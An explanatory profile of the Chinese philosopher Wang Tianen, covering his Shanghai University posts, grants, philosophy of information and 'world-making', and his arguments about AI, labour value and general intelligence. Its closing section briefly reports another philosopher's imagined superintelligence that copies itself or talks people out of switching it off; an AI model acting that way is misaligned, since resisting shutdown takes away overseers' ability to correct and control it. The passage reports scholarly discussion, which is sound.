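# Wang Tianen (王天恩): career, philosophy of information and writings on AI

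## Who is Wang Tianen, and what is known of his career?

Wang Tianen (王天恩, born 1954) is a Chinese philosopher and a professor at Shanghai University. He works on the philosophy of information, the study of what information is and how it differs from matter and energy. In recent years he has applied it mostly to big data and artificial intelligence (AI). He publishes mainly in Chinese, usually with an English abstract. Some journals print his name in the Western order, as Tianen Wang.

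Readers interested in AI are most likely to come across Wang's work in one of two debates. The first is over whether systems such as ChatGPT are on the way to general intelligence. In *数字智能的通用迷思* ("The General Myth of Digital Intelligence"), Wang (2025) argued that they are not, however many tasks they learn to handle. The second, in Marxist economics, is among Chinese scholars over whether an AI system can create value. Marx's labour theory of value traces the value of goods to human labour, but Wang and Jiao (2025) argued in *劳动价值论发展的人工智能前沿* ("The AI Frontier in the Development of the Labour Theory of Value") that AI can create value too. Jiao Chenghuan is a professor at the same Shanghai research centre as Wang. East China Normal University's social science journal put their article first in its issue, under the heading "Restarting the dialogue between technology and the humanities".

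The fullest biographical statement about Wang is a one-sentence author note that Hohai University's social science journal printed with Wang's *信息文明时代的造世哲学* (2020) ("World-Making Philosophy in the Age of Information Civilization"). According to the note, Wang was born in 1954, comes from Lianhua in Jiangxi, holds a doctorate and is a professor. Lianhua is a county in the west of Jiangxi, an inland province in southeast China. Author notes in Chinese journals customarily give a person's native place in this form. This is often the birthplace but can also be the family's place of origin, so the note does not quite prove that Wang was born in Lianhua.

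The same sentence lists his research fields as the philosophy of information, information civilization, philosophical questions about big data and AI, and the "basic theory" beneath them, which consists of description, stipulation and paradox. Information civilization, in Wang's stronger sense, is a stage of human life based on creating information, whereas all earlier civilization worked with matter and energy. Description means representing things that already exist. A stipulation is a standard, such as a unit of measurement or a model, that people must set before they can describe or build anything. A paradox is a contradiction that follows from apparently sound reasoning, as with the sentence "this sentence is false".

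On this account, Wang applies older questions from the theory of knowledge to AI. He is not an engineer, and his writings on AI draw heavily on Marx and contain few experiments.

### Posts at Shanghai University

The evidence for Wang Tianen's posts comes from the affiliations printed with his papers. The earliest dates from June 2017 and appears on a short paper in English for a conference in Gothenburg, Sweden. *The Philosophical Foundations of Informational Ecology* (Wang and Wang, 2017) outlines a theory of the environment in which intelligent agents produce and create information. It lists Wang Tianen at Shanghai University's Division of Social Sciences and the second author, Jinyun Wang, at the university's College of Liberal Arts. Wang Tianen still gave the division as his affiliation in 2020.

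*大数据的存在论意蕴* ("The Ontological Implication of Big Data"; Wang, 2022) is about what big data means for the philosophical study of existence. *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开* ("An Unfolding of Marx and Engels' Labor Theory in Information Technology"; Wang, 2024) is about human work once AI takes over its repetitive part. The 2024 article is the first of the articles covered here to list him in the philosophy department.

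| Date of paper | Affiliation at Shanghai University | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Division of Social Sciences | Wang and Wang, Gothenburg conference |
| 2020 | Division of Social Sciences | Wang, Hohai University journal |
| March 2022 | University only, no unit named | Wang, Wuhan University journal |
| 2024 | Philosophy department; Institute of Intelligent Philosophy and Culture | Wang, *Philosophical Analysis* |
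| May 2025 | Professor, research centre on Marxism in the intelligent age; chief researcher, Institute of Intelligent Philosophy and Culture | Wang and Jiao, East China Normal University journal |
| July 2025 | Professor, at both the research centre and the institute | Wang, Wuhan University journal |

The dates in the table are publication dates, not appointment dates. A professor can belong to several units at once and choose which to list on a paper, and months may pass between writing and publication. The table lists Wang as "chief researcher" at the institute in May 2025 and "professor" there in July, which probably reflects two ways of filling in a form, not a change of job. Likewise, the 2025 papers do not mention the philosophy department, but this is not evidence that he had left it.

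Every paper in the table lists Wang at Shanghai University. The earlier ones place him in a general division of social science, but by 2024 his listed affiliation was an institute whose name refers to intelligence. Either he moved or the university created new units around work that he and his colleagues were already doing. He was 70 or 71 in 2025, past the usual retirement age for Chinese professors, and the notes do not show whether he holds a full-time chair or a post that continues after retirement.

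### Education, earlier career and books

Many basic facts about Wang's academic career are missing. The 2020 note mentions a doctorate but does not give its subject, university or year. The date he became a professor and his posts before 2017 are also not established. He was already in his early sixties by then, so the gap covers most of a normal working life. The subject of his doctorate matters most to a reader of his philosophy, because it would show whether he trained in logic, Marxist theory or the philosophy of science, all of which are evident in his writing.

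His publications under his own name go back a little further than his known posts. In the 2020 article Wang cited five earlier pieces signed 王天恩, all of them in journals:

- "On Information Civilization" (信息文明论), 2015
- an article on information civilization and the language of Chinese art, 2018
- an article on Marx's revolution in philosophy and its present-day development, 2019
- an article on big data, AI and the ethics of world-making, 2019
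- an article on stipulation in what he calls the age of creative construction, 2019

Creative construction (创构) is his term for making something new as a whole out of information. Among these titles and that of the 2017 conference paper, AI first appears in 2019, when Wang was about 65. He may have written on AI earlier, since authors cite selectively, but the sequence fits the order of interests in the author note, where information comes first and AI is a later application.

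Those citations include no books by him, but this is only weak evidence that he has written none, since philosophers often cite only their recent articles. Two titles remain unconfirmed as his: 《理性之翼》 ("Wings of Reason") and 《微观认识论导论》 ("Introduction to Micro-Epistemology"). The second fits his philosophical interests, but that is not enough to attribute the book to him.

### Research grants

Chinese journals also list the grants that supported an article. Three grant numbers appear with Wang's work, two of them at the bottom of the first page of the 2020 article.

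The first, 17AZX003, is a key project (重点项目) of the National Social Science Fund, the central government's main programme for research in the humanities and social sciences. Key projects rank above the general and youth classes in the fund's yearly competition. In the grant number, 17 stands for 2017 and ZX for philosophy. The second, 18JZD013, is a major research project (重大课题攻关项目) of the Ministry of Education, a class for large problems that need a team. The article gives each grant's class and number but not its title, so the exact subjects are unclear from it.

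The third grant, 24&ZD320, supported the 2025 article by Wang and Jiao. It is a major project (重大项目) of the National Social Science Fund, a class above the key projects, for which research teams led by a chief expert submit bids. This time the journal printed the project's title, roughly translated as "Research on digital intelligence technology, the development of philosophy and changes in the paradigm of knowledge production".

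It is not established whether Wang led any of the three projects. Members of a funded team cite the project number in their articles just as its leader does, and either of the 2025 article's two authors could be the link to the grant. The third project's title includes "digital intelligence", the term Wang uses for AI like ChatGPT, so he may have helped frame the proposal, but a shared phrase is weak evidence that he led the project. National public research funding supported his writing on information and AI in 2020 and again in 2025.

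### The name 王天思

The reference list of Wang's 2020 article includes five articles signed 王天恩 and two by 王天思 (Wang Tiansi). It is unclear whether these are the same person, which affects how far back Wang's career goes. The names differ only in the last character. 恩 (*en*, "kindness") and 思 (*si*, "thought") sound different, but they share the same lower half and are easy to confuse in writing.

Both articles support claims central to Wang Tianen's philosophy. The first, on causal relations in big data, appeared in 2016 in 中国社会科学 (*Social Sciences in China*), one of the country's most prestigious journals. Wang cited it for the thesis that civilization is moving from an age mainly of description to one mainly of creative construction. He cited the second, from 2017, for the thesis that human beings are fundamentally informational, with a living body as the carrier. If someone else wrote these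 articles, part of the credit for the two ideas may belong to that person.

A scholar named Wang Tiansi published from Shanghai University. Wang (2007), *从描述的观点看“膜的新奇世界”* ("Seeing the 'Brane New World' from the Descriptive Point of View"), treats theories in physics as different kinds of description. On this view, quantum theory runs into infinities and fits badly with relativity because it describes the world only by quantity, while relativity also describes shape. Membrane theory replaces point-like particles with membranes of finite size. The paper takes it as a description by shape that might stay consistent and might connect our descriptions of the world at different scales.

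There are good reasons to suspect that the two are the same person. The 2007 article came from the School of Social Sciences at Shanghai University, and Wang Tianen later published from the university's Division of Social Sciences. The 2007 article is about description, which is also the first item in the "basic theory" that the 2020 note attributes to Wang Tianen. He also relied on the 2016 and 2017 articles much as authors rely on their own earlier work.

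The name on the 2007 article is probably not a misprint, because the journal also printed it in Roman letters, as "Wang Tian-si". The dates do not fit a single change of name either, because an article from 2015 is signed 王天恩, the ones from 2016 and 2017 are signed 王天思, and the Gothenburg paper of June 2017 is signed "Tianen Wang". The evidence would fit one man using two names in the same years, two colleagues with a common interest, or two relatives, since brothers and cousins in Chinese families often share the first character of their given names.

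No source establishes that Wang Tianen and Wang Tiansi are the same man, so the articles of 2007, 2016 and 2017 should be credited to Wang Tiansi alone. If they are the same man, Wang Tianen was at Shanghai University by 2007, a decade before the first post recorded under his own name, and had published on the philosophy of big data by 2016.

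## How did his philosophy of information lead him to AI?

Wang came to AI through a theory about how people know things and make them. Its two working concepts are description and stipulation. A surveyor who maps a real city is describing streets that already exist, and the map is accurate if it matches them. But the surveyor must first choose a unit of length, a scale and a set of symbols, which nobody can find by looking at the streets. These choices are stipulations in Wang's sense. His author note lists paradox as the third part of his "basic theory", but his 2020 article on world-making philosophy does not use it.

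Wang's ideas build on one another from the theory of knowledge through information civilization, informational ecology and big data to AI. The order of publication only partly matches this sequence, since his article on stipulation came out in 2019, four years after his article on information civilization. He does not explain in these texts what drew him to AI. The publicity around AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017 may have played a part, since he mentions the Go-playing program on the first page of the 2020 article, but this is a guess.

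### Information civilization

In 2020 Wang drew on his 2015 article, "On Information Civilization", to distinguish two meanings of "information civilization". In the ordinary meaning, it is a third stage after agriculture and industry, based on information technology in general. In Wang's stronger meaning, it is the counterpart of agriculture and industry combined, and is based on big data and AI.

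He outlined the idea in English for the Gothenburg conference of June 2017. In *A Preliminary Investigation to the Information Civilization*, Wang (2017) called this civilization a "sharing civilization". The 2020 article illustrates this with a saying he credits to George Bernard Shaw, that two people who swap apples still have one apple each, but if they swap ideas they have two ideas each. Wang also argued in the 2017 abstract that human activity increasingly consists of handling information to control matter and energy, and that creating with information suits human nature best. The abstract already contains the phrase "creative construction" but does not mention AI.

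Other Chinese philosophers used the term "information civilization" differently. At the same conference, Cheng Sumei of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences compared it only with industrial civilization. Cheng (2017) argued in *The meaning of Information Civilization and Its Contemporary Value* that industrial civilization rests on the separation of science from faith and aims at personal material gain, while information civilization rests on interconnection through information technology. Both philosophers see a new form of civilization rather than a late phase of industry, but Cheng locates the change in how people are connected, while Wang locates it in people's ability to create where they could once only alter. Unlike Cheng's claim, Wang's requires a theory of what information is.

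The other Gothenburg paper, on informational ecology, sketches such a theory. Wang and Wang divided the environment of information into four levels. The lowest is a physical network of matter and energy. The next three are the flow of information, its production, and its creation, which drives the whole. The basic feature of this environment is reciprocity, which apparently means that information passing between agents prompts them to produce more.

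Intelligent agents create informational ecology, whereas natural ecology forms by itself. Because the theory refers to "intelligent agents", it can include machines as well as people, though Wang and Wang did not draw that conclusion in their abstract.

### The argument for world-making philosophy

The 2020 article connects these ideas to AI in one argument. It starts with a statement by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines: "information is information, not matter or energy". Wang adds that nature conserves matter and energy, so people can explain the natural world and rearrange parts of it, but they cannot add to it. Information is not conserved, and in Wang's view all of it comes from acts of creation, which he calls creation from nothing. Wiener's claim is narrower, because he distinguished information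 from matter and energy without explaining where it comes from.

Wang next argues that digital coding changed what people can do with information, though he accepts that information existed long before computers. When people work with bits instead of atoms, he argues, they can build a whole connected environment rather than just single objects within one. He treats big data as the platform for this, because builders can work from the correlations in it. This is the least developed part of his argument, since he does not explain how a set of correlations becomes a world.

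The result is the secondary world, an artificial reality that people build on top of the naturally evolved primary world. The secondary world depends on nature, but Wang regards it as the layer closest to people, the "interface" through which they live.

People build this layer with algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers carry out. AI's learning algorithms are tools for constructing the secondary world, and human-like intelligence is one of the things people construct there. Wang ranks human-like intelligence above the others because he considers making people the highest level of world-making, and his ideal model for a made person is a "god". In his view, the arrival of AI completed the foundation of world-making philosophy, though AI is only part of that foundation.

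Wang credits the philosopher Zhai Zhenming with proposing a "world-making ethics" some years earlier, on the basis of virtual reality. He argues that big data and AI justify extending the idea from ethics to philosophy as a whole.

### Mapping a city and designing one

The surveyor's map is an example of description. An example of creative construction, though not one of Wang's, is a designer building a virtual city for an online game. The designer has no streets to copy, and must choose a coordinate system and decide whether things fall, how time passes and how visitors move before placing the first building.

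The surveyor can map one street at a time because the real city's parts are already connected. In the virtual city, only the designer's plan connects the parts, so a bridge belongs there only if the plan includes something for it to cross. For this reason, Wang argues that description proceeds mainly from the parts to the whole, and construction from the whole to the parts.

Stipulations also matter more in construction than in description. A surveyor who switches from metres to feet does not move any street, but a designer who removes gravity changes what can exist in the city. Wang therefore holds that the stipulations behind a constructed world are part of its reality. They are impossible to overlook in construction, but in description they usually go unnoticed, which leads people to think of descriptions as purely objective.

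Wang also claims that a builder can hardly take one reasonable step without a clear grasp of the whole. This is too strong if he means a finished design, because programmers extend virtual worlds piece by piece and write rules that generate landscapes nobody has seen in advance. The weaker claim that some framework has to come first holds up. Wang allows that the first idea of the whole may be rough, even naive in hindsight, and that work on the parts then feeds back into it.

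He applied the point to AI through Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

The term P(H), the "prior", is the probability that the user gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. Wang argues that human beings get their first grasp of the whole from bodily experience, and that a machine must get it from Bayesian probabilistic reasoning because it has no living body. He expected the Bayesian school to become increasingly important in AI.

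A prior is a good example of a stipulation, but the forecast has proved less accurate. ChatGPT and similar systems are built on neural networks that learn by adjusting a very large number of internal weights, and their developers do not begin by assigning probabilities to rival models of the world. They do have to choose a network design, a training objective and training data, so Wang's general claim about stipulation fits these systems better than his specific claim about Bayes.

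### Marx and the algorithm

Wang presents world-making philosophy as a continuation of Marx, who wrote in 1845 that philosophers had only interpreted the world, while the point was to change it. Wang adds a third activity, constructing. He treats the philosophy of interpretation and world-making philosophy as mirror images that together form a more complete philosophy. This extension of Marx is Wang's own, since Marx was writing about people changing conditions that already existed, not about creation from nothing.

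A second idea from Marx matters more to the argument about AI. Marx held that people settle whether their thinking is true through practice, not theory alone. Wang argues that algorithms close the gap this leaves between a theory and the action that tests it. An algorithm is as formal as mathematics, but it also has effects when a computer runs it. He quotes the computer scientist Robin Hill, who wrote that algorithms must "do" and not "be", and adds that an algorithm also "is", but its being and its doing are one. He describes an algorithm as practice in compressed and stored form. A law in a physics textbook describes a regularity that would hold without the textbook, whereas an algorithm, on Wang's account, is itself the law of the world that people create with it.

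This is convincing for worlds that exist only in software. In the virtual city, the traffic algorithm determines how the traffic moves, so there is no separate traffic that it could fail to match. But if engineers use a similar algorithm to run the traffic lights in a real city, drivers may react in ways the engineers did not foresee, and only a trial will show whether the algorithm works. The gap that Marx described therefore remains wherever software acts on the primary world.

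### AlphaGo, the chatbots and "ordinateur"

Wang introduces the argument with three recent events in AI, the first two of which concern Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games and beat human champions. AlphaZero then learned without such records and, in Wang's account, crushed AlphaGo. (AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, was the first program to do this.) These results are good evidence that a machine can discover things human experts do not know.

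Go programs such as AlphaZero are weaker evidence for world-making. Wang wrote that AlphaZero relied on no human knowledge, but its programmers gave it the rules of Go, including what counts as a win. In his own terms, the program explored what followed from stipulations that people had made.

He also quotes Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who played AlphaGo in May 2017, as saying that the program was getting closer and closer to "God". The headline of the news report Wang cites uses the phrase "the God of Go", a figure of speech for perfect play. Ke was praising the program's skill at one game, so his remark gives little support to Wang's suggestion that people are making a god.

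The third event, which Wang mentions only as a suspicion, is the reported invention of a language by Facebook's chatbots. Facebook's researchers had trained the bots to bargain with each other. The training rewarded good deals and did not require normal English, so the bots drifted into repetitive strings of English words. These strings were far from a new language, but they are evidence that a code can change when the training does not keep it fixed.

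Wang's most striking evidence is the French word for "computer", *ordinateur*. He opens the article by claiming that it originally meant "world-making God", and that this was no coincidence, because the French philosopher Jacques Perret had chosen the word. He also quotes a 2018 book on the ethics of algorithms in which Jérôme Béranger raises the possibility that the name was an omen.

Perret's letter, which Depecker (2015) printed in full in *Que diriez-vous d’ « ordinateur » ?*, supports only part of this. IBM France had asked for a French equivalent of "computer", and Perret, a professor of Latin literature at the Sorbonne, suggested *ordinateur* in a reply dated 16 April 1955. He noted that the Littré dictionary had it as an adjective for God "qui met de l'ordre dans le monde" ("who puts order in the world"). So the word did once refer to God, but as the one who orders the world, not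 as its maker.

Perret was not drawn to the word by its theological meaning either. He assured IBM that it had dropped out of theological use, and he thought the feminine form, *ordinatrice*, had the advantage of moving the machine further from religion. In the end he leaned towards *ordinatrice électronique*, but IBM chose *ordinateur*. Depecker does find the link with God unsurprising, given the power that people in the 1950s imagined these machines to have. That gives Wang's reading some support as a comment on the period, but none as an account of Perret's reasons. Wang's argument itself is little weakened, since none of its steps depends on the word.

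### Knowledge and existence after 2020

Two later articles develop the philosophical side. *大数据和创构认识论* (2021), which Shanghai University's social science journal titled "Big Data and Creatructive Epistemology" in English, is about knowledge. The journal's abstract page lists the university's School of Marxism as the affiliation but names no author. Wang very probably wrote the article, since its vocabulary is so close to that of his 2020 article, but this is not confirmed.

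The 2021 article makes creation from nothing part of the definition of creative construction. It also treats two existing proposals as early forms of a theory of knowledge for things that people construct, as opposed to a natural world that they find. Philosophers of computing had proposed a "procedural epistemology", a theory of knowledge based on programs, and philosophers of intelligent algorithms an "epistemology of the algorithm".

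In the 2022 article, Wang argues that big data amounts to an "upgrade" of existence, because data form networks and also draw physical things into networks. For example, when a taxi is booked through an app, its position, bookings and ratings exist as data, and those data help determine where the car goes next. Wang connects this to the two usual Chinese translations of "ontology", the philosophical study of what exists. The older, 本体论, suggests a search for an underlying substance, while the other, 存在论, means the theory of existence. He holds that big data makes sense of the move from the first to the second, and from a view of reality as made of separate things to one based on relations. AI does not appear in the article's abstract.

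According to the author note to the 2022 article, Wang has a doctorate in philosophy and was a professor in the philosophy department by March 2022, although the English byline names only the university.

### Can people make information from nothing?

Wang's argument depends most on the claim that people create information from nothing. In the 2017 abstract on information civilization, he acknowledged that information "needs matter as its carrier and energy for its communication". In 2020 he added that as information civilization develops, matter and energy increasingly become the carrier, while information is the real protagonist. He thus answers the objection that he overlooks the hardware information needs, but he does not show that anything comes from nothing.

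Whether information is conserved also depends on what the word means. Physicists sometimes use it for the complete state of an isolated system, and information in that sense is conserved in standard quantum mechanics. Wang must mean something else, such as content that an intelligent agent can use. But the 2020 article does not define the term beyond adopting Wiener's statement of what information is not.

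The most defensible reading is that the pattern is new. When the designer finishes the virtual city, the computer contains no extra matter, but it holds an arrangement that existed nowhere before, and no information was lost elsewhere to produce it. This reading fits the meaning Perret found in the dictionary, God as the one who puts order in the world, better than it fits a God who creates the world.

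On this reading, though, creation from nothing is very old. A potter gives clay a new shape without making any clay, and a novelist who writes by hand produces a story that did not exist before. Wang agrees that information is older than computers, and that people have been making things for almost as long as they have been trying to understand them. Digital coding adds easy copying, enormous scale and the ability to build an environment as a whole. These differences are large, but they are differences of degree. They could still justify speaking of a new stage of civilization, though on grounds closer to Cheng's than to Wang's.

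## What has he argued about AI's ethics, work and general intelligence?

Wang's ethics of AI follows from his idea of stipulation. If people must set standards before they can build anything, their values enter an AI system before it processes any data. These choices are the subject of world-making ethics, the ethics of worlds that people construct.

Wang cites an interview about the ethics of expanding virtual worlds as the source for Zhai Zhenming's original idea. Ji Haiqing published the interview in the journal *Philosophical Analysis* in 2010. Wang's own article, "Big Data, Artificial Intelligence and World-Making Ethics" (大数据、人工智能和造世伦理), appeared in the same journal in 2019. A year later he cited it for the view that ethical problems in an age of world-making form a whole. He concluded that philosophers need the theory of knowledge and the sciences, as well as ethics, to solve them.

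### Values in the premises

Wang's example in 2020 was an algorithm that decides what people see. He took it from Lü Shan, who wrote in 2019 that algorithms lack the professional ethics of a gatekeeper, such as a newspaper editor. Lü argued that people who let algorithms choose their information must make sure the algorithms also show them challenging or important things, not only "relevant" ones. The passage closely resembles a 2011 talk on "filter bubbles" by the American activist Eli Pariser.

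A small calculation, which is not Wang's, illustrates the point. Suppose a news app ranks stories by the formula

score = c + w × i,

where c is the probability that the user will click, i is 1 for a story of public importance and 0 for any other, and w is a weight that the developers choose. A celebrity story has c = 0.10 and i = 0, and a report on the city budget has c = 0.04 and i = 1. The celebrity story comes first if w is below 0.06, and the budget report comes first if w is above it. Nothing in the users' behaviour tells the developers what w ought to be, and leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. So Wang is right that the premises carry values, even when the developers do not notice that they have chosen any.

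He also makes the stronger claim that no decidable line separates facts from values in world-making. The news app is a counterexample, because its developers can check c against the clicks they record, but no number of clicks can confirm w. A critic needs this distinction to say that the app's predictions are accurate but its priorities are wrong.

The premises do not fully determine how a learning system behaves, either. Its developers choose the objective and the training data, but its behaviour also depends on what it picks up in training, as with the Facebook bots that drifted away from normal English. Wang treats the selection of information as an early and mild case, and he expected "world-making algorithms", a level above data mining and deep learning, to raise far larger questions of value. He does not say which values developers should choose, or who should have the authority to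 choose them.

In his view, the largest stipulations concern the direction of human evolution. People already alter their bodies while AI develops alongside them, and Wang wrote that human and artificial agents will both coexist and merge as they evolve. He counts this merged intelligence as part of the secondary world, the artificial layer that people build on nature. He leaves open whether merging would be good and whether individuals could refuse it.

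### The end of repetitive work

Wang's writing on work takes up an old puzzle, an apparent contradiction in what Marx wrote about labour. In *The German Ideology*, written in 1845 and 1846, Marx and Engels called for the abolition of labour. Yet in 1875 Marx wrote that labour would become life's prime want in a future communist society.

Wang resolved the puzzle in 2024 by separating two kinds of activity. The labour to abolish is toil that loses its meaning through repetition, which in his view includes much digital labour. The labour that people will want is free, conscious and creative activity, which he calls "information work". He argues that people can return to creative activity as a natural result of AI taking over repetitive labour.

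Other Marxists would object to the word "natural". For Marx, work is alienated when workers must sell their labour and someone else controls both the work and the product. Repetition makes this worse but does not cause it, and a well-paid designer can be alienated too. Another scholar, Wang Shuixing (2021) of Jiangxi Normal University, shares the hope that free labour will become life's first want. But in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* ("AI Examined through Marx's Labour Theory of Value") he argued that AI cannot end wage labour by itself, and that the technological revolution must be combined with a social one.

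Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) were more pessimistic about the technology in *Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that AI creates the technical conditions for emancipation, but they argue that it also displaces living labour and creates new forms of alienated work, some of it hidden. They think open-source communities can help workers regain some control over the means of production, but not enough to end capital's control of the technology. They look to China's political system to do that. Wang's argument needs an account of ownership of this kind, because a company that automates its repetitive work may just employ fewer people.

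Wang's division of labour assumes that AI will take the repetitive work and leave the creative work to people, but AI systems now write software and prove new theorems. This weakens the suggestion that everyone whose repetitive job disappears will find creative work. It does not refute his claim about meaning, since people still enjoy chess even though programs play it better.

### Can AI create value?

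In Marx's labour theory of value, a commodity's value depends on the average labour time that society needs to produce it. Machines only pass on the value of the labour that went into making them, a little to each product, while living human labour adds new value.

Suppose a machine took 1,000 hours of labour to build and makes 10,000 chairs before it wears out, so it passes on 0.1 hours of value to each chair. If a worker also spends 0.2 hours on each chair, the chair is worth 0.3 hours, leaving aside the wood. If an AI system replaces the worker, in the standard Marxist account the value falls to 0.1 hours plus a small share of the labour that went into the AI. The factory may produce more chairs, but the AI adds no value of its own.

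Wang and Jiao reject this last step. Their argument relies on objectification, Marx's term for people putting their abilities into an external object, as a carpenter puts skill into a table. They hold that earlier products objectified people's creative power, while general AI objectifies creativity itself. A loom, for example, fixes its inventor's idea in a mechanism that repeats the same motions, but an AI system can produce designs its makers never thought of. They conclude that AI can create value, and that only this understanding of AI justifies the claim. They apparently regard AI as living labour in objectified form, which would let them keep Marx's principle that value comes from living labour.

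In *A Critique of Misinterpretations of Marx's Labor Theory of Value*, Su Ye and Qi Shengqing (2026) start from almost the same premise, that AI is an outward expression of human creativity, but reach the opposite conclusion, that it is still a tool and cannot create value independently. In their view, the idea that machines create value is a mystification that arises when capital replaces workers with technology.

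Other critics rely on Marx's distinction between concrete and abstract labour. Concrete labour is a particular activity, such as weaving or programming, and it produces use value, or usefulness. Abstract labour is human labour regardless of its kind, and it forms value. Yu Tianyu (2025) argued in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* ("Rethinking Marx's Labour Theory of Value under the Challenge of AI") that AI can replace people in concrete production without changing the source of value. *Autonomous Labor or Automatic Production?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about generative AI, arguing that the technology is an intelligent machine, not an intelligent person.

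This objection is difficult for Wang and Jiao because it applies however creative AI is. If value by definition comes only from human labour, even a machine that invents everything produces only use value. Wang and Jiao would have to show that the definition should change, or that AI's activity counts as human labour because human creativity is its source. The second option is close to the standard view, which also traces a machine's contribution back to its makers. They would then need a way to measure how much of the value is new and how much the AI merely transfers, which their abstract does not provide.

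However, *Labor Theory of Value in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also traces value creation by machines to the human labour congealed in them. The dispute matters to Marxists because Marx explained profit as surplus value, the value that workers create beyond their wages. If machines create value too, an owner could profit without exploiting anyone. In *On the Commodification of Labor Power* (2026), Cheng Meng defended the older theory against the view that knowledge has become a source of value. He says this view confuses a larger role for knowledge with a change in where value comes from. The same reply would apply to creativity.

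### Wider generality and general intelligence

In a 2025 article on "digital intelligence", his term for systems such as ChatGPT and Sora, Wang distinguishes between two Chinese terms. 通用性, or generality, is the range of tasks and contexts a system can handle. 通用化, or becoming general, is the change by which AI would become general intelligence. Wang holds that the two are incommensurable, meaning they share no common scale. He argues that even if developers could extend a system's generality without limit, it would not become general intelligence, because that requires a fundamental paradigm shift.

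The journal's English abstract obscures this by using "generalization" for two different things. One is 泛化, the machine-learning term for handling cases not in the training data, which Wang says digital intelligence does extraordinarily well. The other is becoming general, which he says it will never do. An English reader could easily think he contradicts himself.

Wang does not name the new paradigm in the abstract. The closest thing to a clue is his description of digital intelligence as AI "on the level of information encoding". This may mean that general AI would have to work with information itself, not just its coded form. That is a guess, though it would fit his philosophy of information. Without an account of the paradigm, nobody can tell whether a new system belongs to it.

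Wang argues that with ChatGPT, big data brought human contexts into the machine as natural language, and that with Sora, which generates video, developers extended this to situations in the world and to language in a broader sense. He sees this widening as the real importance of digital intelligence.

This July article is in tension with the May article on value, in which Wang and Jiao wrote that the development of general AI means that people have begun to objectify creativity itself. If they were referring to an AI that does not exist yet, their argument does not show that ChatGPT creates value. If they meant present systems, Wang was describing as general the same systems that he said two months later could not become general. The articles are compatible if "general AI" in the May article refers to a line of development rather than something already achieved, but then the claim about value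 is mostly about the future.

AI's record in 2026 bears on only part of Wang's position. His claim that generality never adds up to becoming general is conceptual, so no list of achievements can refute it. Wang could accept that a system had matched people at every known task and still deny that it had become general, but he would then have to explain what the system lacked.

Wang wrote that digital intelligence can surpass individual humans "within the scope of the given big data". The phrase suggests a limit, though he did not say that digital intelligence fails everywhere outside that scope. AI has since solved long-open mathematical problems, and their solutions were not in anyone's data.

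If the scope of the data means the answers it contains, these results show that digital intelligence is not limited to it. Wang could reply that the data included the definitions and methods behind the new proofs. But human mathematicians also learn definitions and methods from earlier work, so on this wider reading the remark no longer distinguishes digital intelligence from people. The comparison with individual humans is also out of date, because the whole profession had failed to solve these problems. These results do not prove that AI has become general in Wang's sense. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof, and success there is weak evidence of ability in work that depends on a body or on other people.

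### Where other philosophers put the break

Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, also rejects the idea of a smooth path to advanced AI. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) criticized the view that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages on one continuous line. He identified three ruptures: a technological one, in which AI changes from a tool into an agent; a philosophical one, in which superintelligent systems become subjects that know things; and an ontological one, in which these systems change human existence.

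Yang discusses Wang in connection with this last rupture. According to Yang, Wang took the idea that AI brings an "upgrade of being" from the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who holds that some inventions open up a new possible world and so revolutionize how people exist. Yang thinks "upgrade" suggests too much continuity to describe superintelligence and proposes a "leap of being", after Kierkegaard's leap of faith. This criticism overstates Wang's belief in continuity. Wang uses "upgrade" to describe what happens to human existence, and in his 2025 article on general AI he insists that there is a break in the development of the machines.

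The two philosophers differ more over what present methods can do. Yang's example is RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot control model trained on both robot movements and internet data. When its developers added step-by-step reasoning, it could work out which object would serve as an improvised hammer. Yang sees a degree of agency in this. If he is right, familiar kinds of training can produce a qualitative change in AI. Wang denies that they can produce the one needed for general intelligence. But the hammer example is modest evidence of agency, and Yang calls his article philosophical speculation about future possibilities.

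Wei Yidong (2025) of Shanxi University takes a middle position in *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("What Path Should AI Development Take?"). He describes systems with a "quasi-mind" that carry out cognitive tasks through interaction, and places them between machines without minds and a future general AI with an embodied mind. Wang's two paradigms do not obviously include such a stage.

The French philosopher Daniel Andler comes closer to Wang's conceptual thesis. According to a review by the sociologist Huang Houming, 黃 (2026), in *AI 與人類智慧* ("AI and Human Intelligence"), Andler argues that intelligence is more than the ability to solve problems. People also understand the situations they are in and change them by acting, whereas AI has no situations of its own. Andler can therefore hold this position however many problems AI solves. Wang says that digital intelligence already brings world situations into its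 processing through data, so to use Andler's answer he would have to explain how having data about a situation differs from being in one. His 2026 article in *Guangdong Social Sciences*, titled *Context-Situation Continuum Insights in Machine Understanding Inquiry* in English, is on this subject.

### Control, alignment and regulation

As of late 2026, Wang has no known article or talk on loss of control over AI, how to align it with human values or how governments should regulate it. His point about premises would be relevant to alignment, since developers have to decide what a system should aim at, but he does not apply it to that problem. Yang reads Wang and Zhao as stressing the positive side of the "upgrade of being", but that reading does not show what Wang thinks about the risks.

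Yang discusses control in his own article, where he imagines a superintelligence that learns people mean to switch it off and responds by copying itself or talking them out of it. He also proposes a kind of contract under which humans and machines would not harm each other. He and his colleagues cover value alignment in *放心与放大*, a Fudan booklet on AI for good. Chinese philosophers of AI are therefore discussing these questions, and Wang may have addressed them somewhere, but no position on them can safely be attributed to him.
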